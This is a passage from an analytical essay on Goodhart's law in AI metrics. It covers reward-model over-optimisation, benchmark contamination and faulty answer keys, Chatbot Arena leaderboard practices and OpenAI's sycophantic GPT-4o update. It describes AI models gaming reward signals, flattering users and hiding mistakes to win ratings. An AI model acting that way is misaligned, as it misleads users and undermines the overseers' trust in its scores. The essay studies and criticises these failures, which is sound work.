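Majka and El-Mhamdi classify what happens to the goal as the regulator demands ever higher scores:

| Form of Goodhart's law | Effect of demanding ever higher scores |
|---|---|
| None | The metric still helps to tell the accepted options apart, and the goal rises to its maximum. |
| Benign | The metric stops telling the accepted options apart, but the goal still rises to its maximum. |
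| Weak | The expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum. |

The example with the normal distribution is benign. Among proposals that score above a high threshold *m*, the correlation between metric and goal is about 1.41/*m*, or 0.14 for scores above 10. The metric is a poor guide to which of these proposals is best, but all of them are likely to be good. The heavy-tailed example is weak, because past a certain point higher scores bring no more of the goal.

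For the strong form, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is worst served. An assistant that hides its mistakes might fit this pattern, if more concealment earned it better ratings and served its users worse. In their example, the expected value of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*k* − 1), where *m* is the required score. If *k* is 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected value to a quarter. The exponent grows when the error's heavy tail is somewhat thinner, so the goal then falls faster. Their calculation proves that harm is possible but does not show how often real metrics behave this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier shown, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), that metric and goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores if the error's tail is thicker than the goal's.

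A score out of 100 limits how far a proposal can be overrated, unlike open-ended metrics such as revenue, usage or METR's time horizon. But it does not limit the harm, since an assistant rated 99 could still do serious damage that the ratings don't reflect.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. They regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for advanced AI and conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their first claim is convincing for goals that nobody can observe, because a community would have to see the goal decline to find the turning point. The mathematics allows all four outcomes, so it does not establish their claim about the default. A community cannot settle that question without studies of how common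 heavy tails are in real applications, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call for.

### Selection, diverted effort and gaming

In the calculations above, the community only selects from what is on offer. Once a metric brings rewards, people also change what they work on. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, so that science, art and physical education do not count.

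In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to show how much harm optimizing a proxy can do. In the model, resources are limited, every valuable feature uses some of them, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value.

Neth's numerical example has two features, *x* and *y*. Their sum is the goal, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. For an AI assistant, *x* could be the quality of its factual answers and *y* the quality of its advice. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with each feature at about 3.32. Suppose the assistant starts at 3 and 3, and the community measures only factual answers. Its developers put all their resources into factual answers until *x* reaches 4.25 and *y* falls to 0. The total drops from 6 to 4.25, although the metric rises by more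 than 40 per cent.

An assistant that started at 2 and 2 would end up at the same point, but its total would rise from 4 to 4.25, so full optimisation is not always worse than doing nothing. Neth shows that it is worse if an omitted feature matters so much that losing it completely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever the gains elsewhere. Many communities probably meet this condition, since few would accept an assistant whose advice was worthless. The result concerns only where the process ends, so it can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins.

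Developers can divert effort in this way honestly, by working hard on what the community has asked for. Gaming, by contrast, raises the number by means that do not serve the goal, such as training on leaked test questions. An auditor who looks only for cheating will miss the damage from selection and diverted effort. A more accurate metric reduces the damage from selection. The remedy for diverted effort is to measure the neglected tasks as well, or to weaken the rewards. The remedy for gaming is to use inspections and tests that nobody can prepare for.

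Hanson is right that a noisy metric cannot divert the effort of traders, who do no work on the assistant, but a futarchy also depends on the people who write proposals and those who carry them out. Under the rules he suggests, anyone whose proposal passes receives $1 million, which would attract many proposals and so intensify selection for high scores. The team that carries out the winning proposal knows which score will settle the shares. If traders expect the team to raise that score by neglecting whatever the test leaves out, or even by cheating undetected, they will pay more for the shares, and the proposal is more likely to win even if nobody manipulates market prices.

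### How reward models revealed the curve

AI developers have studied these effects most closely in reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers, so a developer can train an assistant on far more judgements than people could supply. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a developer optimises too hard for such a score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models.

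They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, β log *d* replaces β*d*, which makes the decline more gradual.

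Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. At least in this experiment, researchers could forecast the decline, but only because they could observe the gold score. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no more good than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn this may depend on their settings.

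Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors cannot by itself explain the decline, because the gold score would then have risen whenever the proxy score did, just as E[*G* | *M*] rises with *M*. Either the errors were of another kind, or one of the other mechanisms was also involved.

Those experiments used GPT-3 series models, which are now far out of date, but researchers still find the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240, then averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

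Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much more data helps. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log *C*, *K*),

where *C* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence from the original model, or *d*² in the earlier notation. Optimisation beyond about log *C* brings no further benefit and risks a decline. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *C* only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so five hundred times as much data increases this term by about 40 per cent.

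The measured peaks matched this prediction closely. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A curve based on log *C* without the square root explained 99 per cent, so the experiments are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The experiments also used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges to future work. Even so, a community should not expect to make an assistant safe to optimise heavily just by collecting many more ratings.

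Not every proxy produces a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a bias that is equal for every answer does no harm, and cites work that found steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement under different conditions. A community that sees its metric and its goal improve together in the first year therefore cannot infer what will happen in the second.

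### Which defences a futarchy can use

Manheim reviews several ways to make a metric harder to exploit. Some leave people unsure how evaluators will judge them, which is awkward for a futarchy because traders must know what determines a share's payout. He notes that development impact bonds, which repay investors according to the results of an aid project, also need a metric that is fixed in advance and gives a result quickly when the bond matures.

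Secrecy works because people cannot prepare for a measure they do not know. But it weakens trust, and it becomes less effective as people work out from past rewards what evaluators are looking for. Officials may also leak the details, especially if good results reflect well on them. A futarchy cannot keep the definition of its metric secret, but it can withhold the test cases. The invented community already does this by having its auditor draw the questions long after members have chosen a proposal. Traders need to know only how the auditor will draw them. Someone who sees the questions early could still sell them to the developer or trade on them.

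In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the paper, Manheim (2020) suggests announcing in advance that a random draw at the end of the period will choose the metric. This would suit a futarchy, because traders can price a lottery. Suppose a draw on settlement day selects accuracy, satisfaction or safety compliance, and each share pays one cent per point on the selected metric. Based on the invented forecasts, P would be worth 88.3 cents, R 88.0 and Q 85.5.

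Shares that pay on the average of the three metrics have the same prices. So for traders who care only about the expected payout, the draw is no better than an average at stopping P. Either method cuts the reward for inflating satisfaction by two thirds, compared with using satisfaction as the only metric. The draw saves money because the auditor has to measure only one metric. But members may find it unfair that chance decides what counts, and weights left to chance fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

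Diversification means measuring several things so that developers can neglect less. Each extra measure costs money, makes the system harder to understand and needs checking for its own weaknesses. Adding measures gives little protection if they all share a flaw. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects while its pupils cheat in every exam. Neth adds that even a large set of measures can omit something important if nobody knows how to measure it. A futarchy can use diversification freely, as long as it states before trading begins how the measures will determine the decision.

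Specification after the fact means choosing the metric after people have acted, so that they cannot aim at it and evaluators can ignore gamed results. But participants get feedback late, and whoever chooses the metric can favour friends or justify a decision already made. In a futarchy, if the choosers could pick any metric, traders would be betting on what they will pick, and the choosers would be strongly tempted to trade in the market or take bribes. Manheim's safer version lets an uninvolved party discard or reweight parts of a metric that everyone already knows, under a procedure announced beforehand.

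Traders could price such a rule. Suppose an independent panel may cancel any gain in satisfaction it finds came from gaming, so that the shares pay as if satisfaction had stayed at 80. If P's entire rise to 90 comes from gaming and the panel has a 50 per cent chance of discovering this, P is worth 85 cents and still beats R at 82. P loses only if the chance of discovery exceeds 80 per cent, so occasional audits would not be enough. Hanson's veto market also settles part of the definition later.

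Some of Manheim's other suggestions don't depend on uncertainty. Before adopting a metric, a community can ask people to imagine how they would game it, and then close the gaps they find. It can also stop rewarding scores above a certain level. If satisfaction shares paid nothing extra above 85 points, P's lead over R would shrink from eight points to three. Such a ceiling removes the reward for real improvements as well as false ones, and people may treat it as a target. Manheim (2020) cites a limit on flight crews' working hours, which airlines then tried to get as close to as possible.

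Neth considers a strategy of stopping as soon as things get worse and then building a better proxy. This requires people to notice the decline, though they need not be able to measure it exactly. Replacing the proxy also does not solve the problem permanently. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings less improvement.

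A futarchy could review its metric at fixed dates and settle existing shares under the old definition, so traders would know what they had bought. To be useful, the review needs a second measure that does not affect any share's payout. Experts could grade a few hundred real conversations after each decision, as they did in the original validity test. If accuracy rose by six points but the experts' grades did not improve, members would have reason to change the metric before using it for another decision.

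## Accuracy as the yardstick

Accuracy suits a betting market. Once someone has written the questions and the correct answers, a computer can mark thousands of responses cheaply. Anyone who repeats the test under the same conditions should get nearly the same score, so traders who lose money have little to dispute.

Even very hard questions can be easy to mark. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains hundreds of mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits its answer as a short program, which a computer runs and checks. People already bet on the scores. The question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* on the prediction site Manifold pays out on the highest accuracy anyone has reported by the end of 2026.

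Written proofs take far more work to grade. Experts who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs needed two days of intensive review. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold" for being basically correct.

### Rare errors and costly errors

Accuracy counts every error as equally bad. Suppose that 1 per cent of an assistant's answers contain dangerous medical advice, and that its community is considering software to flag them. An auditor tests it on 10,000 answers, 100 of them dangerous. Software that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 harmless answers, so it is 99 per cent accurate. A detector that finds 80 of the dangerous answers but flags 300 harmless ones makes 320 mistakes, so it is 96.8 per cent accurate.

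| Invented results | Never flags anything | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | **99%** | 96.8% |
| Recall (share of dangerous answers found) | 0% | **80%** |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | undefined | 21% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1 | 10,000 | **2,300** |

Recall alone is a poor guide, because software that flags every answer has a recall of 100 per cent. Precision alone is no better, since a detector could raise one alarm, get it right and miss the other 99 dangerous answers. A cost-weighted score combines both kinds of mistake:

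cost = *c* × misses + false alarms,

where *c* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. The detector costs less than doing nothing when 20*c* + 300 is below 100*c*, which is true whenever *c* exceeds 3.75. Ranking by accuracy amounts to setting *c* at 1. A community that judges the software by accuracy has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that missing dangerous advice is no worse than reviewing a harmless answer.

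The result also depends on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among the cases tested. If the auditor tested the same detector on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless answers, its accuracy would be about 88 per cent and its precision 96 per cent, while the software that never flags anything would be only 50 per cent accurate. So the metric's definition must specify the mix of cases.

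The same problem affects the invented community's test of 2,000 random questions. If 1 per cent of members' questions are about drug doses, the test will contain about 20 of them, and an assistant that got them all wrong would lose only one percentage point. The auditor could add several hundred questions about doses to reduce the effect of chance, then weight the results by how common such questions are and how much harm a wrong answer does. Members would have to vote on the weights for harm, because no test can determine them.

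### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The invented community's scoring rule does not penalise wrong answers. If the assistant has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If the rule deducted one point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the assistant would do better to say "I don't know".

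The size of the penalty determines how confident the assistant should be before it answers. If it is right with probability *p* and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the community sets this to zero at *p* = *t*, which gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50 per cent, three points for 75 per cent and nine for 90 per cent.

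In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) want benchmarks to adopt this rule. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They argue that scoring without penalties helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

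A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text, including facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Developers could then train the model to say when it doesn't know, but this would lower its scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Models taking FrontierMath are also told that a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero.

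Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks have to change. If developers only added tests for hallucination, then on all the other benchmarks a model that guesses would still outscore one that admits ignorance. Letting models look up facts doesn't remove the problem, they argue, because guessing still scores better whenever a search finds nothing useful. They also want each question to state the threshold, because a model can then adjust its caution to it, and developers need not agree on the right one.

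Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic is sound, but benchmarks may explain less hallucination than they claim. They surveyed scoring rules but did not compare models trained with and without the penalty. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which could reward "I don't know" in training regardless of how public benchmarks score it. They also concede that their rule treats all errors as equally serious and ignores other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

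Even so, the size of the penalty can change the invented community's decision. Out of every 100 questions, the assistant would get 81 right and 9 wrong under Q (stricter refusals), or 86 right and 12 wrong under R (better factual data), and would refuse the rest. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, Q scores 81 − 9*k* and R scores 86 − 12*k*. R scores higher when the penalty is one point (74 to 72), but Q scores higher when it is three (54 to 50). They tie at *k* = 5/3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 62.5 per cent. A penalty of three corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent, so members who want the assistant to answer only when it is at least that sure should prefer Q, provided that they care only about these questions and the assistant's behaviour does not change.

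Penalties can push a score below zero, which is a problem for shares that pay one cent per point. The community can avoid this by giving *t* points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, which produces the same ranking. With *t* at 0.75, Q would score 88.5 and R 87.5. An assistant that said "I don't know" to every question would score 75, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers.

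### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

So far, the auditor has known which answers are right. That was often not the case with SWE-bench Verified, which developers long used as a standard measure of coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model repairs the code without seeing the tests used to judge the repair. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older one.

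OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task had not specified. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

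The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found hard. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", says this is still well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9.

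Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software's developers had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task did not mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

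These examples show why contamination is so harmful when tests are also faulty, because a model that has memorized the original repair passes while one that writes a good repair of its own fails. They do not show how many points contamination added. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The replacement benchmark had similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), while panels of five engineers found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its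 recommendation of the benchmark.

Some of these faults raised scores. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many such tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. To find out whether an answer key is fair, an auditor should check a random sample of passes as well as failures.

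Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in its own benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In May 2026 the benchmark's page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems revised and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the models' rankings stayed similar. Errors that lower all the models' scores together rarely change which of several proposals wins, but they mislead anyone who needs to know how good the winner is.

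Corrections to a benchmark also complicate bets on its score. In May 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 16 per cent chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach 80 per cent by the end of the year. On 12 June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the corrected problems. Part of the rise came from the new model and part from the correction, so traders needed to predict changes to the benchmark as well as progress in AI. Under Manifold's rules, an updated version counts if it has "comparable difficulty", which someone has to judge.

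Corrections can also come after a bet has paid out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found problems with two questions that had affected earlier scores. In a test of 48 questions, two are worth about four points, nearly as much as R's lead over Q. A futarchy could publish the marked answers, allow a month for challenges, and then pay out on a final score.

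To check for contamination, a community can keep some questions from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI holds some back. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems available to OpenAI in Tiers 1 to 3, and 42 per cent of those held back. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the available problems and 55 per cent of those held back. Epoch considers neither difference statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so the comparison gives no sign that access helped, though it includes too few problems to rule out a small advantage.

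### When every proposal scores nearly the same

A good test with a correct answer key can still become useless for choosing between options. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest achievable score. If the best models are indistinguishable but still far from that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated. A small test can fail to separate models long before they master it. Epoch AI once reported a record score of 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro on *FrontierMath Tier 4*, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was one problem out of 48, which could easily have been luck.

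Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks to be highly or very highly saturated. Their index is

*S* = exp(−(gap/standard error)²),

where the gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth best. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*.

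This choice greatly affects the index. If a test has 2,000 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 95 and 93, the index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be below 0.01, which counts as very low. When the researchers repeated their analysis using the full number of questions, more than 80 per cent of the benchmarks moved into a different category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

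They also found that benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. The invented community also draws new questions for every test, in addition to keeping them private. Larger tests were less saturated, which follows partly from the formula but also makes practical sense, because more questions can reveal smaller differences.

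Suppose the assistant eventually reaches 97 per cent, and traders expect one proposal to raise this to 97.5 and another to 98. The prices would differ by half a cent. The futarchy might adopt neither proposal, because Hanson's rule requires a price difference to clearly exceed the bid-ask spread. If it did adopt one, a test of 2,000 questions would hardly show whether traders had been right, because its margin of error is about 0.7 points.

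Members should first ask whether the remaining errors matter. If they don't, and the test is valid, the task is solved and the community can judge proposals by another metric. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter, so the old test could keep catching proposals that would make the assistant much worse. But a rise in accuracy from 97 to 98 per cent removes a third of all errors. If members ask 100,000 questions a month, that prevents 1,000 wrong answers, some of which could be dangerous.

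If the errors do matter, the community needs a more sensitive test. AI developers usually move to harder benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which several models score above 90 per cent. It also warns that developers may omit a test because it is expensive or the result would look bad.

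The harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), may be too hard. It consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Software checks each proof, so there is no answer key to get wrong or leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17. Epoch AI could still rule out that the models it had tested had learned the solutions in training, because their training data ended before anyone found them.

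Such a test may measure progress in mathematics for years, but it would not help a community whose members ask about tax forms. The community would do better to draw extra questions from topics where its assistant still makes mistakes, since these questions are harder but still reflect what members need.

Another approach is to examine how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and kept only the newer models' correct answers, with their reasoning and tool use. An AI judge compared these records in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The error was less than a fifth of what it would have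 been if they had assumed that every newer model had the average ability of the earlier ones.

The method was less dependable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of ten cases, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. It also made larger errors in three of the four fields when the judge could not see the models' reasoning, which many companies hide. A futarchy should not settle bets this way yet, but an auditor could use the method to look for differences that the scores no longer show.

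Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. A futarchy could add such a rule to its regular reviews of the metric. For example, it could choose a new test for later decisions once the best proposals score within one point of each other.

### Decisions that suit accuracy

Accuracy is a good choice when experts agree on the answers, errors are about equally serious, and the options do not differ much in how often the assistant refuses. If the invented community adopts R and must choose between two suppliers of tax data, it can draw new tax questions, test the assistant with each supplier's data, and pick the more accurate version. It would need enough questions to tell the two versions apart, and an answer key that neither supplier had written.

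The test questions must also match the work the model will do. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A community that wants help with programming could choose the wrong model if it relied on a mathematics test, even a carefully marked one.

Accuracy is much less useful for choosing between P and Q. Their forecast scores differ by only one point, although P would train the assistant to please its users and Q would make it refuse more of their requests. Members who care about either effect need another measure.

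## User satisfaction as the yardstick

Users can tell whether an explanation of a tax form made sense to them, which no answer key records. Communities that want this information usually measure user satisfaction, in one of three ways: users rate an answer after reading it, vote for the better of two answers, or keep using the assistant. The invented community's scale from 0 to 100 could be based on any of these measures, and each might favour a different proposal.

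### Ratings, votes and continued use

A rating records how one person felt about one answer just after reading it. Ratings are easy to collect, and users can give them for any kind of question. But users who don't rate answers have no influence on the score, and a rating can't reflect faults the user discovers later.

Votes between two answers remove one source of error, because a generous rater and a strict one can still agree on which answer is better. But the winning answer may still be bad. Voters on public voting sites are also volunteers, who may not want the same things as a community's members.

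Continued use can be measured without asking users anything, and it includes those who never leave ratings. But it doesn't show why people come back, which may be out of habit or for lack of an alternative. An assistant that needs three attempts to answer a question also receives more messages than one that needs a single attempt. Heavy use can even accompany harm, in which case a developer who judged a chatbot by message counts would record harmful conversations as successes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages in such logs ascribed grand significance to the user.

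All three measures leave out people who don't use the assistant but are affected by its advice. If a member asks whether she owes her sister an apology and the assistant says no, the member may be satisfied, but none of the measures includes her sister's opinion.

### What users know that testers do not

Test designers have to guess what users will ask. Users bring their own questions, and they know what they need the answer for and how much they already understand. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticise the best-known voting site at length but agree that multiple-choice tests have failed to reflect the open-ended ways people now use AI.

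Users also seem to know where an assistant will help them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants before each of several decisions whether they wanted to discuss it with a chatbot. Participants asked for the chatbot more often in the cases where they later found it useful and enjoyable. Their expectations were therefore consistent with their later opinions, though those opinions may have been wrong.

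Low ratings may be more informative than high ones. OpenAI, which collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users may give it to an answer that helped them or to one that flattered them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

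The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and one added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

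Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' unease, the company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

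By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

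Neither account includes the test scores or separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, which would have been reward over-optimisation, but much better evidence that users' approval failed as a check on it. OpenAI had the authority to overrule the A/B test, but a futarchy that had voted to use thumbs ratings as its success metric would probably have adopted the update.

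### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks visitors to write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. From the votes it calculates a score for each model. If models A and B have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the estimated chance that A wins a vote between them is

1/(1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)).

In the Chatbot Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of the time, and a model with an 11-point lead just under 52 per cent. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

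Singh and colleagues collected data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for models that handle images.

The best of 27 scores is usually partly due to luck, but how much is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures cannot be right, because testing more versions should increase the gain. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger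 model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the critics had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected even that to disappear as new votes came in. It correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. It also denied favouritism, noting that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that Cohere, where several of the critics work, had tested nine models that way. Arena did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

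Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing, from 27 versions, the one whose style best suits the voters. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true only if Arena's voters want what other users need. Willison describes the voters as a large community of model enthusiasts, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may overfit their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

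The site also gives developers prompts they can use for training, and the largest developers get the most. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

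Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts. Their experiment shows that a developer can prepare a model for Arena's kind of prompt, but it didn't measure how many human votes this would win.

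A community could avoid much of the dispute by inviting a random sample of its members to vote and publishing the results for every version it tests. It would still have to find out whether its members vote for answers that serve them well.

### Whether people prefer flattery

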